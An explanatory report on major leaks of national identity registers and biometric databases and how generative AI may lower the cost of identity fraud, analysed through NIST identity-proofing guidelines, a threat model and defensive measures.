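# Leaked Government Identity Data and AI-Enabled Fraud and Impersonation

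## How people prove who they are, and what a threat model is

Identity fraud is the use of another person's identity, or an invented one, to get money, services or access. It relies on names, birth dates, identity numbers, and pictures of documents and faces. Governments hold this information about almost everyone they govern, and governments and the companies that check their documents have lost control of the records of hundreds of millions of people. Some of these losses came from break-ins, others from insiders who misused lawful access or people who put files where anyone could find them. A leak here means any such loss in which the data reached people with no right to it.

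Generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound and video on request, makes new uses of leaked identity records possible. It can animate the face in a portrait and make a recorded voice speak new sentences. With a few facts about a household, it can write a letter that passes for one from the tax office. Whether leaks and AI together have increased fraud, and by how much, is a separate question that is harder to measure.

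What an impostor can do with a leaked record depends on what institutions accept as proof of identity. Much of the vocabulary for this comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) describe how an online service should establish who its users are. NIST wrote them mainly for federal agencies, but private firms and state governments may use them too, and the terms apply reasonably well to banks.

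### Opening a bank account from a phone

Suppose Marta Novak, a real and honest applicant, wants to open a bank account without visiting a branch. The bank must first do identity proofing, which links an applicant to a real person before anyone issues an account or credential. The enrolment volume of *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into resolution (which person is this?), validation (are the documents and facts genuine?) and verification (do they belong to the applicant?).

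Marta types in her name, date of birth, address, phone number and national identity number. The bank learns only who she claims to be. Two Marta Novaks may share a birthday, so the bank relies mainly on the number as an identifier, a value that picks out one person from everybody else. Typing in the number doesn't prove that she is Marta, since her employer and her doctor's receptionist have it as well. Temoshok and colleagues do not accept knowledge of a Social Security number, the nearest US equivalent, as evidence of identity.

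The bank asks Marta for evidence, and she photographs both sides of her identity card. NIST grades evidence as fair, strong or superior. A mobile phone account can count as fair. Strong evidence carries a portrait or another biometric and comes from an issuer under regular outside oversight. Superior evidence also contains data that the issuer has digitally signed, so a computer can check the signature and nobody has to judge how the card looks. Digital credentials work the same way, and *AI fraud accelerates US’ shift toward cryptographic digital identity* (Kimery, 2026) describes NIST, Congress and the Treasury as moving toward them.

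A photograph of a card has no digital signature to check, so software looks for the expected layout and security features, compares any machine-readable strip with the printed text, and tests whether a physical card was in front of the camera. The software makes mistakes. Temoshok and colleagues require that it accept no more than one in ten forged documents and reject no more than one in ten genuine ones. Those limits would be loose if this were the only check, which is one reason the bank runs others.

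Next the bank compares Marta's details with a register. The best source is the body that issued the number or document, or a service with direct access to its records. In the United States, the Social Security Administration issues Social Security numbers and state motor vehicle departments issue driving licences. The bank can also use a regulated company that compiles identity data, such as a credit bureau. NIST also requires a search of death records. If everything agrees, the bank knows that a living Marta Novak exists with this number and birth date. It still doesn't know that she is the person holding the phone, because anyone with an accurate copy of her details would pass the same check. The bank should not tell a failed applicant which detail was wrong, because a thief with unreliable data could use each refusal to correct it, a practice known as data washing.

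The next step is to check that the documents belong to the applicant. Marta films her face, and face matching software decides whether the film and the portrait on her card show the same person. Liveness detection looks for signs that a living person is at the camera. The bank could instead post a code to her registered address, make a tiny deposit into an account she already has and ask her the amount, or put her on a video call with a trained employee. NIST does not allow knowledge-based verification, meaning questions about personal facts, for this step.

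Marta passes, so the bank opens the account and sends a notice to an address it has confirmed, which would alert the real Marta if an impostor had applied. It also registers an authenticator, which shows that the person present is the person who enrolled. Marta's authenticator is a cryptographic key on her phone, which she unlocks with a fingerprint. When she logs in, the bank sends a new random number, the phone signs it with the private half of the key, and the bank checks the signature against the public half, the only half it has. The bank checked Marta's identity at enrolment, but from then on it checks whether the person logging in controls her key, which a thief can't get just by knowing things about her.

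Two years later Marta's phone falls into a lake. Account recovery is the procedure for getting back in without the usual authenticator, and NIST recognises several routes. Marta can use a long random code that she wrote down at enrolment, or a short one that the bank sends to an address she registered earlier or to a friend she named in advance. Failing those, she can repeat the identity proofing. If the bank kept a good copy of her evidence or a biometric sample, it may repeat only the verification step. In that case the bank again relies mainly on the film of her face to keep a stranger from her money. A criminal who cannot steal the key may find it easier to pose as Marta and claim to have lost it, so NIST requires the bank to notify the account holder after every recovery.

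### Something known, something held, something bodily

Security engineers sort the ways people prove their identity into three kinds of factor: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone or hardware key; and something they are, such as a face or fingerprint. Using two different kinds together is multi-factor authentication. NIST's *Digital Identity Model* counts a PIN plus a password as one factor, because anyone who can coax one out of a person can probably coax out the other.

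Passwords are weak mainly because they can be copied. If Marta types hers into a convincing fake of her bank's website, the thief can use it repeatedly. A one-time code on her phone is safer because it soon expires and works only once, but the fake site can pass it to the real bank before it expires. Codes sent by text message are also vulnerable because they go to whoever controls the phone number, and a criminal may get the number moved to another SIM card. NIST still allows codes by text message or phone call, but it classes them as a restricted method and requires services to offer an alternative. A key like Marta's can resist all these attacks because the phone can tie its answer to the real site's address, so an answer made for the fake site won't work at the bank.

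Under NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, a service must normally disable an authenticator after at most 100 consecutive failed attempts. An attacker who makes 100 guesses at a random six-digit code has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The chance is much higher if Marta chose the six digits herself, since many people choose a date, and a national register contains everyone's birthday. NIST therefore tells services to compare each new password with a list of common, expected or already compromised ones, and to require at least 15 characters when the password is the only protection.

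The bank can replace a copied password in a minute, but Marta can't replace her face. Her face was never secret either. The authentication volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) notes that a camera can capture a face or an iris and that people leave fingerprints on what they touch. Some systems can revoke a biometric template, the numerical summary they store for comparison, and make a new one from the same face. Few such products are available, and a new template does not affect photographs already in circulation.

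Face matching is also probabilistic. NIST wants a stranger to match by accident no more than once in 10,000 attempts. That rate assumes the stranger makes no effort to look like Marta, so it is a poor guide to how often a deliberate impostor would match. For both reasons, NIST permits a biometric for logging in only alongside a physical device.

### The NIST assurance levels

NIST published the fourth and current revision of its guidelines in July 2025, adding controls against forged media. The guidelines grade services on three scales, each with levels from 1 to 3. The identity assurance level (IAL) rates the proofing. IAL1 requires one piece of evidence and is meant to stop mass automated enrolment and the simple use of stolen personal data. IAL2 requires more evidence and stricter matching, to counter forged or stolen documents and more targeted attacks. IAL3 requires a supervised session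 on site, with a trained agent watching in person or by video link, and a biometric sample that the provider keeps. The authentication assurance level (AAL) rates the login. AAL1 requires one factor, AAL2 requires two, and AAL3 requires two including a key that cannot leave its device. The federation assurance level (FAL) covers cases where one organisation vouches for a user to another. Marta's card and face would reach IAL1. For IAL2 she would need either a second piece of evidence, such as her phone account, or a document with signed data that the bank can check. Her key and the fingerprint that unlocks it meet AAL2.

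### What a threat model contains

A level describes a defence, but whether that defence is adequate depends on who is attacking and with what. A threat model specifies the asset, the attacker, what the attacker already has, what each attempt costs, how many attempts the attacker can make, and the checks the attacker must pass. "AI can fake a face" is not a threat model because it leaves out whose face is faked, how much the fake costs, and what else the bank checks.

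The entries on cost and scale can be combined in a formula. Let *V* be what a fraudulent account is worth to the attacker, *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *c* the cost of each attempt. If the attacker spends a fixed sum *F* on preparation and then makes *N* attempts, the expected profit is *N*(*pV* − *c*) − *F*. Suppose, using invented figures, that an account yields €500 and one attempt in fifty succeeds, so an attempt brings in €10 on average. If each attempt costs €40, the attacker loses money on average and has no reason to try. If each costs €2, 10,000 attempts yield an expected €80,000 before subtracting *F*. The bank's defences are equally good in both cases, but fraud becomes a serious problem for the bank when attempts cost €2.

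Here is the model for remote account opening, filled in for two attackers.

| Part | Must find or steal each victim's data | Holds a national register and generates media cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | An account in the victim's name, with any credit attached to it | The same |
| Attacker | Criminals after money | The same, perhaps with less skill |
| Already holds | Next to nothing, or the contents of one stolen wallet | Number, name, birth date and address for most of the population, in some cases portraits or document scans |
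| Cost per attempt | Researching the victim, obtaining or forging a card, finding someone who can pass for the person on it | A look-up and some computing, plus a phone number or address that the attacker controls |
| Scale | As many victims as the attacker has time to research | Up to the size of the register, unless the bank notices the volume |
| Checks | Register, document, face, confirmation code, fraud signals | The same |

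Three entries have clearly changed: what the attacker holds, what an attempt costs, and how many attempts are possible. A leaked register moves the cost of research from *c*, which the attacker pays for each victim, to *F*, which the attacker pays once. AI-generated media lower the cost of the card and the face.

The checks are the same, but some of them now give less protection. An attacker who copies Marta's entry out of the register will pass a comparison with that register nearly every time. Multiplying the odds of passing each check, as if the checks were independent, also becomes unsafe, because one leaked record supplies the identity number, the text for the forged card and perhaps the portrait to animate.

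Leaked data doesn't weaken other checks. Knowing Marta's address doesn't give an attacker access to her post, and Temoshok and colleagues regard posted codes as a reasonable deterrent to high-volume attacks, though relatives and mail-forwarding fraud can get round them. The recommended fraud signals include a phone number that has recently moved to a new SIM card, a run of applications from one device, and a mailing address that is a virtual post office box. A leaked register doesn't help an attacker avoid any of these, so each attempt still takes some effort or money.

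Temoshok and colleagues list forged evidence, identity theft, automated enrolment and fake video feeds as threats, and treat AI as something that can carry out or enlarge each of them, not as a separate threat. The table supports this, since the second attacker needs no new row. They say every form of remote proofing is vulnerable to some degree to forged media fed into the system in place of the camera's picture. They add that live capture and tests for a real person at the camera make this harder but don't cover every case.

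The assumption that an attacker starts with nothing is partly outdated. NIST designed even its lowest proofing level with stolen personal data in mind, and its example of automated enrolment is bots filing benefit claims with stolen records. Most real criminals fall somewhere between the two attackers, so any one leak, or any one improvement in AI, probably changes less than the table suggests. How much less depends on values the model doesn't specify, mainly how often a generated card or face passes the checks and how much criminals were already paying for the same data before the leak.

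## Major leaks of national registers and biometric databases

The second attacker in that table, who starts with a national register, is realistic. *Data breach at Denmark’s national population register exposes 8.8 million people* (Martin, 2026) lists Israel, Turkey, India and Argentina as countries that had breaches on a similar scale before Denmark did. The cases differ a lot in what data leaked and in how much anyone other than a criminal has confirmed.

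Reports of such cases often use "leak" and "exposure" interchangeably. In an exposure, someone has left data open or moved it outside its safeguards, but nobody has shown that an outsider copied it. In a 2015 case that Martin recalls, two unencrypted CDs with details of more than five million people in Denmark's register went by mistake to the Chinese Visa Application Centre in Copenhagen. The authorities said they had no evidence that anyone had copied the discs, so this counts as an exposure. People whose data has leaked should assume that criminals can get it. After an exposure, the risk is harder to judge, because a lack of evidence can mean that nobody copied the data or that nobody was keeping logs.

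The reported size of a leak can also be misleading, because sellers benefit from exaggerating it and agencies benefit from counting narrowly. The two may also be counting different things, since one person can have several accounts and one account can take up several database rows.

### Names, numbers and addresses

In April 2016 someone posted a database of 49.6 million Turkish citizens online for anyone to download. Each entry gave a national identity number, name, sex, date and place of birth, address, and the first names of both parents. The Associated Press checked ten non-public identity numbers against the names in the file and eight matched, indicating that the data was largely genuine. Nobody has publicly established how it got out. The people who posted it mocked the weak encryption and a password hard-coded into the software's interface. Turkish ministers called the data old and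 pointed out that the number of entries was close to the size of the electoral roll, which the election board shares with political parties. If the ministers are right, the file may have come from a copy that the government had lawfully shared, rather than from a breach of the register itself.

The age of the data is less reassuring than the ministers suggested. Someone on a 2009 electoral roll may well have moved since, but their identity number, date of birth and mother's name are the same.

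India's Aadhaar programme gives each resident who enrols a 12-digit number and stores their fingerprints, iris scans and portrait with it. In January 2018 the *Tribune*, an Indian newspaper, reported that one of its journalists had paid an anonymous seller on WhatsApp 500 rupees (about $8) and received a username and password for an official portal ten minutes later. Anyone who logged in could enter an Aadhaar number and see the holder's name, address, phone number, email address and photograph. For another 300 rupees the seller supplied software for printing Aadhaar cards. The newspaper suspected that the logins came from local operators the government had engaged to help residents with their records.

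The Unique Identification Authority of India, which runs Aadhaar, replied that someone had misused a search tool meant for handling complaints and that the biometric database was intact. Both statements are consistent with the *Tribune*'s findings. The authority also argued that the displayed details were useless without the holder's biometrics, but this is true only of checks that require a fingerprint or iris scan, not of a hotel clerk looking at a printed card. The authority later filed a police complaint that named the reporter.

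The headline figure of a billion people was the number of records accessible through the portal, and nobody has shown that anyone copied them all. The *Tribune* bought a login that let it look people up one number at a time. The authority could end that access by cancelling the login, but officials cannot revoke access to the Turkish file because it is a copy of the data.

In October 2021 a Twitter account published the identity-card photographs and personal details of 44 well-known Argentinians, including the president, Alberto Fernández, and the footballer Lionel Messi. The details came from the Registro Nacional de las Personas (RENAPER), the office that issues the country's identity cards. Someone then offered on a hacking forum to look up any Argentinian on request. The Interior Ministry said that nobody had broken into the register. It had found that someone had used a Health Ministry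 account with remote access to government systems to look up 19 of the photographs at the moment they appeared on Twitter. The Interior Ministry was investigating eight government employees.

The seller said he had a copy of the entire register, which would cover more than 45 million people. To prove it, he gave the news site *The Record* the details of a person its journalists had picked, including the processing number from that person's card. This is decent evidence that he could look up any record, but it doesn't show that he had a full copy, because someone with a working login could have passed the same test.

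The Latvian case is better documented than any of these. The Road Traffic Safety Directorate (CSDD) is a state-owned company that registers vehicles and issues driving licences. Intruders broke into its systems on the night of 7–8 August 2026, according to media reports cited in Xinhua's *Latvian president seeks prosecutor's review after massive data breach* (2026). They took records of customer payments made since 2008. Antoniuk reported in *Latvian officials resign after cyberattack exposes data on 1.2 million people* (2026) that the records covered more than 1.2 million people, about two-thirds of the population, and 200,000 companies and other legal entities. That count comes from the agency's own analysis, not a criminal's advertisement.

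The road agency's first statement, carried in nra.lv's *Kiberuzbrukums CSDD, nozagti klientu dati* (2026), listed the stolen data as names, personal codes (Latvia's identity numbers), payments and their dates, number plates and addresses. The agency said that no phone numbers, email addresses, usernames or passwords were stolen, and that some of the addresses were incomplete. Each receipt carried the payer's identity number, so 18 years of receipts came close to being a register of the country's adults.

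Daily Baltic's *CSDD clients can check personal data stolen in cyberattack* (2026) reports that customers can log in and see their stolen records exactly as the attackers got them. This is unusually helpful, since most leak victims get only a general list of the kinds of data involved. The CSDD also restricted a service that gave a vehicle's make and model to anyone who entered its number plate. A fraudster could have used the service to add detail to the stolen records.

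In September, a commission set up by the Transport Ministry found that the attackers had got in through a flaw in one of the CSDD's web applications (Daily Baltic, *Commission finds CSDD cybersecurity gaps after August attack*, 2026). Incomplete security testing, poor network protection, weaknesses in software development and the lack of multi-factor authentication all helped the flaw persist. The attackers could then extract data in bulk over an extended period because the agency had too few controls on the volume of requests and too little ability to detect unusual activity. The commission also questioned why the agency had kept historical personal data for so long, which Latvia's data protection inspectorate will look into.

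CERT.LV, the national team that responds to computer security incidents, called the attack targeted, prepared in advance and technically competent. It also told the public broadcaster that the agency had not met several mandatory security requirements. The attacker may well have been capable, but the commission's findings suggest that a less capable one could also have got far. The CSDD's head, Aivars Aksenoks, said his staff had discovered the intrusion themselves and stopped it within several hours, and that Tet, the telecoms company the agency paid for some of its security monitoring, had raised no alarm. Tet replied that it looked after only parts of the network. The agency's management and supervisory boards decided to step down.

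### The French count and the seller's count

France Titres, also known by its older initials ANTS, is the Interior Ministry agency that issues passports, identity cards, driving licences and residence permits. It detected an intrusion on 15 April 2026. A seller using the name "breach3d" was soon offering the data on criminal forums, and several different figures for the size of the leak circulated.

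Jean-Didier Berger, a junior minister at the Interior Ministry, told the National Assembly that the leak affected 11.67 million accounts belonging to individuals and professionals. He was replying to Latombe's question *Fuite des données ANTS*. The seller claimed to have 18 to 19 million records. The Paris prosecutor, Beccuau (2026), wrote that 12 to 18 million lines of data were for sale and that the agency had confirmed the data was authentic.

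The agency confirmed that the data on sale was real, but not how much of it there was. Biometric Update's *French gov't confirms hack of at least 18M records* treats the seller's total as the government's own. heise's *Agency for Secure IDs Hacked* offers two possible reasons for the gap between that total and the figure of 11.67 million accounts. The seller may have exaggerated, or people to whom the agency had issued several documents may appear several times. In the second case, both numbers could be roughly right. Older data might also have swelled the total, since Biometric Update mentions a September 2025 claim about 12 to 13 million of the agency's records, which the agency declined to confirm. The sellers, however, said the data came from a new breach. The 11.67 million figure is the better guide to the number of people at risk, although it counts accounts rather than people.

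The attacker stole usernames, titles, names, email addresses, dates of birth and account numbers. Some accounts also had a postal address, place of birth or phone number, and professionals' accounts had official accreditation numbers. According to Berger, the attacker got no biometric data and none of the supporting documents that people upload with their applications. This matters most because an agency that issues passports also holds scans and fingerprints. INCIBE's *Security incident at France's national digital identity agency* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, adds that passwords and bank details were safe. These assurances rest on the agency's own investigation.

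None of these lists includes passport or identity card numbers, so the French data is less useful than the Turkish or Latvian data to a fraudster trying to pass a bank's check against a register. It is better suited to deceptive messages. Many people will believe a message that gives their correct name and date of birth and appears to come from the office where they applied for a passport. The agency told users to watch for suspicious calls and messages (Paganini, 2026, *France’s ANTS ID System website hit by cyberattack, possible data breach*).

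The agency did not say how the attacker got in, and much of what the public knows comes from the attacker. *Piratage de l'ANTS* (Dessigny, 2026), a written question to the government from an opposition member of parliament, repeated the hacker's account that changing one digit in a request to the portal brought up somebody else's data. The hacker called the flaw really stupid. Security engineers call it an insecure direct object reference, meaning the server checks that a user has logged in but not that the requested record is theirs. Dessigny presented the flaw as fact, but *« Une faille vraiment stupide »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) described it in the French conditional, which marks a claim as unconfirmed. On 25 April, police arrested a 15-year-old they suspect of being "breach3d", and a court placed him under judicial supervision.

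The agency closed the portal for thirteen days to install new security measures, including multi-factor login. Multi-factor login is useful, but it wouldn't by itself stop the attack the hacker described, because he could have logged in legitimately to his own account. The data protection authority decided in October to inspect the agency (Rees, 2026, *Fuite de données*), so an official account of the flaw may yet appear.

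### Portraits and fingerprints

The Indian portal and the Argentine register both displayed photographs. A passport-style portrait is in practice biometric data, because face-matching software can use it, so text and biometric records are not fully separate categories. The largest known leak of such portraits with identity numbers came from El Salvador.

In April 2024 a user called "CiberinteligenciaSV" posted a 144-gigabyte collection of Salvadorans' personal data to a hacking forum. According to Resecurity's *Massive Dump of Hacked Salvadorean Headshots and PII Highlights Growing Threat-Actor Interest*, it contained 5,129,518 high-definition photographs, each labelled with the person's identity number. A separate database contained names, dates of birth, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses. *Salvadoran Citizens Data Breach* (2024), an entry on the breach-checking site Have I Been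 Pwned, lists nearly 6 million records in the database, with just under a million different email addresses, and over 5 million photographs. Resecurity, which sells monitoring of criminal markets, estimates that the collection covers more than 80 per cent of El Salvador's population.

Both organisations judged the photographs to be real, but nobody has publicly established where they came from. Rumours on social media pointed to Chivo, the government's Bitcoin wallet, because the number of records seemed to match its user base, but the leaker denied on Telegram ever having claimed that Chivo was the source. Another theory attributes the leak to Guacamaya, a group of politically motivated hackers. Resecurity doubts this because the group says it attacks mining companies, the police and the military, and because the leaker had earlier denied belonging to it. According to Biometric Update's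 *El Salvador data breach includes selfies and ID numbers*, the poster seems to have tried to sell the collection before giving it away.

According to Biometric Update, the portraits alone would probably not get past a system that checks for a living person at the camera, and the personal data attached to them is the greater concern. Many Salvadorans already had photographs of themselves on social media under their own names, but a fraudster who wanted to open an account would normally have had to find the identity number, birth date and address separately. The leak supplied all of these with the photographs. The article also says that the photographs would have been useless to a thief if whoever held them had stored them as encrypted templates, apart from the other data. That is good advice for a company that only needs to recognise its customers, but an office that prints identity cards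 has to keep the pictures themselves.

In 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which handles human resources for the federal government, disclosed that intruders had taken the background-check records of 21.5 million people, including their Social Security numbers. These files cover people who applied for sensitive government work, and they can contain past addresses, relatives, debts, drug use and notes from interviews. OPM first said the intruders had the fingerprints of about 1.1 million of these people, and that September it raised the figure to 5.6 million. A congressional investigation found that the intruders had used a login belonging to a contractor that carried out background checks, and that OPM had been slow to require two-factor authentication.

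The figures for the OPM breach come from the government rather than from someone selling the data, but the government's first figure was about a fifth of its second. American officials named China as the leading suspect, and spying explains the choice of target better than bank fraud does, however the files have been used since. OPM said at the time that experts saw only limited ways to misuse the fingerprints, but that this could change as technology improved.

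Fingerprints are harder to get than images of faces, which people post themselves, but fewer remote checks would accept a stolen fingerprint. When Marta Novak unlocks the key on her phone with her finger, the phone checks the print and the bank never sees it. A thief with an image of her fingerprint would still need her phone and a physical copy of the finger that could fool its sensor. The risk is greater at a desk or border post where a scanner compares a finger with a central database.

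### The Numident file

The Numident is the US Social Security Administration's master file of every Social Security number it has issued, with each applicant's name, birth date, birthplace and parents' names. In August 2025 Charles Borges, then the agency's chief data officer, filed a whistleblower complaint alleging that members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, had put a copy on a cloud server without the required security monitoring. An internal risk assessment had warned of "catastrophic impact" if the data were compromised, according to *What Did DOGE Do With Your Data?*, a newsletter from American Oversight, a group that sues for government records. Borges did not say that an outsider had copied the file. The agency replied that it knew of no compromise and that the data was stored in an environment cut off from the internet.

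DOGE's access to the agency's data was already before the courts. A judge restricted it in March 2025, and the Supreme Court lifted the restrictions in June. On 16 January 2026 the Justice Department, acting for the agency, filed a "Notice of Corrections to the Record" in the same case. Vladeck, in the legal newsletter *Bonus 203*, counts six material misstatements to the court that the department corrected, five from declarations by agency staff and one from the department's own brief.

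The government admitted in the notice that DOGE members had used links to share data through Cloudflare, an outside company whose servers the agency had not approved for the purpose. Borges had said they were doing this. The agency could not determine what they had shared or whether it was still on the servers, according to a news report reproduced by Rep. Larson's office in *Trump administration admits DOGE accessed personal Social Security data*. A DOGE member had also sent an encrypted file to DOGE affiliates outside the agency. The government believed the file held the names and addresses of about 1,000 people, but the agency could not open it to check.

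The admissions in the notice support Borges's allegation about Cloudflare and show that the agency had been wrong about what happened on its own systems. But they concern files that DOGE members sent to places they shouldn't have, not a copy of the entire Numident on a cloud server, and the notice does not refer to his complaint. American Oversight therefore goes too far in writing that the notice "seemingly confirmed" his allegations, though the agency's mistakes do make its earlier reassurances less convincing.

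The dispute was still open in November 2026. *Senators push Bisignano on DOGE's SSA moves after 'inadequate responses'* (Bracken, 2026) reports that two Democratic senators, Sheldon Whitehouse and Ron Wyden, wrote to the agency's head in July that he had given them "inadequate responses" for fourteen months. They also wrote that the agency had yet to determine with certainty what data DOGE had shared. Another whistleblower alleged that a former DOGE engineer had told colleagues he had the Numident and the agency's death records on a thumb drive and meant to use them at his new private employer. According to American Oversight, investigators were looking into this allegation in March. In November the group sued for emails that mention the file, the cloud server and thumb drives.

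On this evidence, the Numident case is an exposure rather than a confirmed leak. If the thumb-drive allegation is true, it may be the largest leak of identity data in American history, because the two files together cover more than 500 million living and dead people. But the allegation is second-hand, based on what the engineer reportedly told colleagues, and no outsider has publicly produced a record from the file.

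### How people got access

Most of these leaks came through someone else's login or an insider, so nobody had to break the register's own defences. The buyers in India and the lookups in Argentina relied on logins that the state had issued to other people. OPM's intruders had a contractor's password. In Israel, in a case Martin lists for 2006, a contract worker at a ministry took a copy of the population register home, and others later turned it into a searchable program that circulated online. France and Latvia are exceptions, since both attacks apparently began with a fault in a public website. The source of the El Salvador leak is unknown.

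A population register that only its own staff could consult would be fairly easy to guard, but hospitals, town halls, banks and the police all need access to it. Each of them has staff with passwords, and some of those staff are careless and a few will sell access. When officials say that a register "was not breached", as they did in Argentina and India, they may be right about the central computer even though outsiders have used these passwords to read its data.

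Defences therefore have to match how the attackers got access. A second factor at login would have hindered whoever used the Health Ministry's account in Argentina and the people who had the contractor's password at OPM. It would not have stopped the Israeli contract worker, who was entitled to log in, and would have done little to stop an Indian operator willing to sell his own access. A limit on how many records one account can request catches a different set of attackers. If a clinic normally looks up fifty people a day and one night requests fifty thousand, software can cut it off without identifying the user. The Latvian commission said a professional monitoring service would normally be expected to notice such activity. But a limit wouldn't have caught the 19 lookups in Argentina, which were few enough to pass for ordinary work.

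Deleting old data is the only measure that helps against all of these attackers, and it costs very little. It is hard to see why the CSDD needed to keep identity numbers on receipts from 2008 for 18 years, though it presumably had a reason to keep the receipts themselves.

This pattern comes from cases that became public, often because someone boasted or tried to sell the data. Foreign intelligence services do neither, and if their thefts more often involve technical break-ins, the public cases make insiders and borrowed passwords look more dominant than they are.

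### What can be changed, and which checks accept it

A victim's options after a leak depend mostly on whether the data can be replaced. How a thief can use the data depends on whether it was leaked with a name and ID number, and on which identity checks it can be used to pass.

| Data type | Can the person change it? | Linked to a name and number? | Checks that accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date, birthplace, parents' names (Turkey) | No | Yes | Comparison with a register; questions about personal facts |
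| Identity number with name and address (Denmark 2026: 8.8 million people, through one company's lawful access) | The address, yes. The number seldom, since it is meant to last a lifetime | Yes | Comparison with a register; any form or call centre that treats knowing the number as proof |
| Email address, phone number (France) | Yes, with some trouble | To a name, but to no identity number in the French lists | None by itself. It lets a fraudster contact the victim, and codes sent there still reach the real owner |
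| Past payments, vehicles, jobs, relatives (Latvia, OPM) | No | Yes | Questions about personal facts |
| Scans of identity documents, which companies that check customers also hold and lose | Yes, by getting a new document, though the old scan may still pass where nobody checks for cancellation | Yes, both are printed on it | Remote checks that accept a photograph of a card |
| Portrait (El Salvador, Argentina, India) | No | Yes, in all three cases | Face matching, if nothing tests for a living person or the test fails; a clerk looking at a card |
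| Fingerprints (OPM) | No | Yes | Scanners at desks and borders; a phone's own sensor, for a thief who has the phone and a copy of the finger |
| Voice recording | No | Only if the holder of the recording kept them together | Telephone services that recognise customers by voice; relatives and colleagues, who do the same |

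## Identity numbers as names and as proofs

An identity number can serve as a name or as proof of identity. A hospital that files Marta Novak's X-rays under her number is using it as a name, to distinguish her from other patients who may also be called Marta Novak. A stranger who learns the number gains nothing at that hospital. A pharmacist who gives Marta's medicine to anyone who can recite the number is using it as proof, so the same stranger can collect her prescription.

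The harm from a leaked identity number depends on how organisations use it. A number works as proof of identity only while impostors don't know it, yet people have to disclose it every time they use it. When someone copies a register, the numbers stop working as proof for everyone, even people whose entries the thief missed, because organisations can't tell which numbers have leaked. By contrast, a bank can change a single stolen password without affecting its other customers.

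### The Danish leak

Danes use ten-digit numbers from the Central Person Register (CPR) for healthcare, banking and dealings with the state. In September 2026 someone obtained the names, addresses and CPR numbers of about 8.8 million people. Only about six million people live in Denmark, but the register holds some 11 million entries because it keeps those of people who have died or moved abroad. The leak did not include people who had asked the register to protect their names and addresses.

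Danish law lets private firms with a legitimate interest look people up in the register. *‘A deeply serious incident’: Denmark’s CPR breach hits 8.8 million* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the access terms cover only people the firm has already identified individually. The intruder used the account of one such firm, Pays, an Odense company with two employees. The account made well over 14 million lookups, far more than the company's number of customers could explain, and the system apparently did not enforce the terms.

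The Danish tabloid B.T. reported in *Medie* (2026) that the intruder had access for 21 days and 17 hours from 10 September, but seems to have stopped using it on 20 September. The register charges firms for each lookup, and nobody noticed the misuse until the evening of Friday 2 October, when staff preparing September's invoices came across a very large bill. Christina Egelund, the minister responsible, admitted in B.T.'s *Misbrug af CPR-adgang stod på i ti dage* (2026) that the safeguards had not been good enough and that the warning lights should have come on.

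An anonymous hacker then told the newspaper *Politiken* that he was responsible. B.T.'s *It-kriminel hævder at stå bag CPR-angreb* (2026) reports his claim that he got in with a former employee's leaked password, "123456". He gave *Politiken* a file of 8,749,975 CPR numbers, which fits the official figure. Emil Hørning, a security expert who examined the file for the newspaper, thought it likely that the hacker was telling the truth about himself and his method. Pays confirmed that it was the compromised company, but the password claim rests on the hacker's word and on *Politiken*'s review of the older leak he said he had used, in which at least three Pays accounts, including the administrator's, had that password.

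The hacker also said that AI had written the program that fetched the data. *Politiken* asked two experts to review the code, which is more than 40,000 characters long. *Medie* (2026), a second B.T. article, reports that they agreed. The hacker denied having strong technical skills and said that any AI model released in the past year or so could have written the program. Because of a bug, it searched for people born in 1877 instead of 1977, so the file contains nobody born in 1977. This is an easy mistake to make because CPR numbers record only the last two digits of the birth year, but an experienced programmer would probably have noticed that a whole year was missing.

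If the hacker's account is right, AI made a modest contribution. It let someone with less skill write software to submit searches and save the results, which a competent programmer could have done without help. The password mattered more than the code.

On 6 October Laila Reenberg, who heads Denmark's civil protection agency, told a press conference that people could no longer identify themselves with a CPR number. B.T.'s *Styrelse* (2026) adds that Danes often gave the number when phoning a doctor or collecting prescription medicine. Reenberg said that most systems already required MitID, the national digital login, or some other second factor. She advised other businesses to send the customer a one-time code by text or email. That works only if the business already has the phone number or email address on file, because an impostor could otherwise supply their own.

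At the same press conference, Mikkel Leihardt, a department head at the digitalisation ministry, said that CPR was intact as a system. His remark is defensible if he meant the number as a name, because each number still belongs to one person and hospitals can go on filing X-rays under it. Reenberg was talking about the number as a proof, so the two officials' remarks need not conflict. Rønn (2026), in *Professor*, had already quoted an academic's view that Danes must stop thinking of the numbers as secret.

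Egelund said on 5 October that it was too early to tell whether anyone would need a new number, and ordered a security review of the whole system, according to B.T.'s *Minister efter orientering* (2026). Three days later she said that the review should help establish whether the system could be made safer before the government decided on any larger rethink (B.T.'s *Digitaliseringsminister varsler snart nyt om CPR-systemets fremtid*, 2026). New numbers would not help for long if pharmacies again accepted them as proof of identity.

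Meanwhile the ministry wrote to all 1,039 companies with access to the register, including banks, insurers, law firms and trade unions. It reminded them that they must appoint someone responsible for security and keep checking which employees can see the data, according to B.T.'s *1039 virksomheder har fået indskærpet sikkerhed efter CPR-læk* (2026).

On 23 November the register's staff discovered a second intrusion, in which someone had accessed the data of 11,000 people. Monitoring of lookups, which the register introduced after the first leak, stopped it (Jyllandsposten's *Endnu et CPR-læk med 11.000 personer er blevet opdaget*, 2026). The next day police charged an 18-year-old from south of Aarhus with unlawful access to a data system. They arrested him, seized computers and a phone, and soon released him (B.T.'s *Hjemmeboende 18-årig sigtes for ulovligt at hente 11.000 CPR-numre*, 2026).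 Nobody knows how much more data the intruder would have taken without the monitoring, but it evidently detects a leak faster than an invoice does. Egelund now says that the whole CPR system needs modernising, and the ministry expects to finish its review before Christmas.

### How the Social Security number became a proof

The United States began issuing Social Security numbers in 1936 to keep each worker's wage record separate. Two years later, a wallet manufacturer in Lockport, New York, put a sample Social Security card in its wallets, printed with the real number of a secretary at the firm. Many buyers used the number as their own. In 1943, 5,755 people were using it, and over the years more than 40,000 reported it as theirs. This was a nuisance for the government's bookkeepers, and the secretary had to get a new number, but hardly anybody at the time would have accepted the number as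 proof that someone was her.

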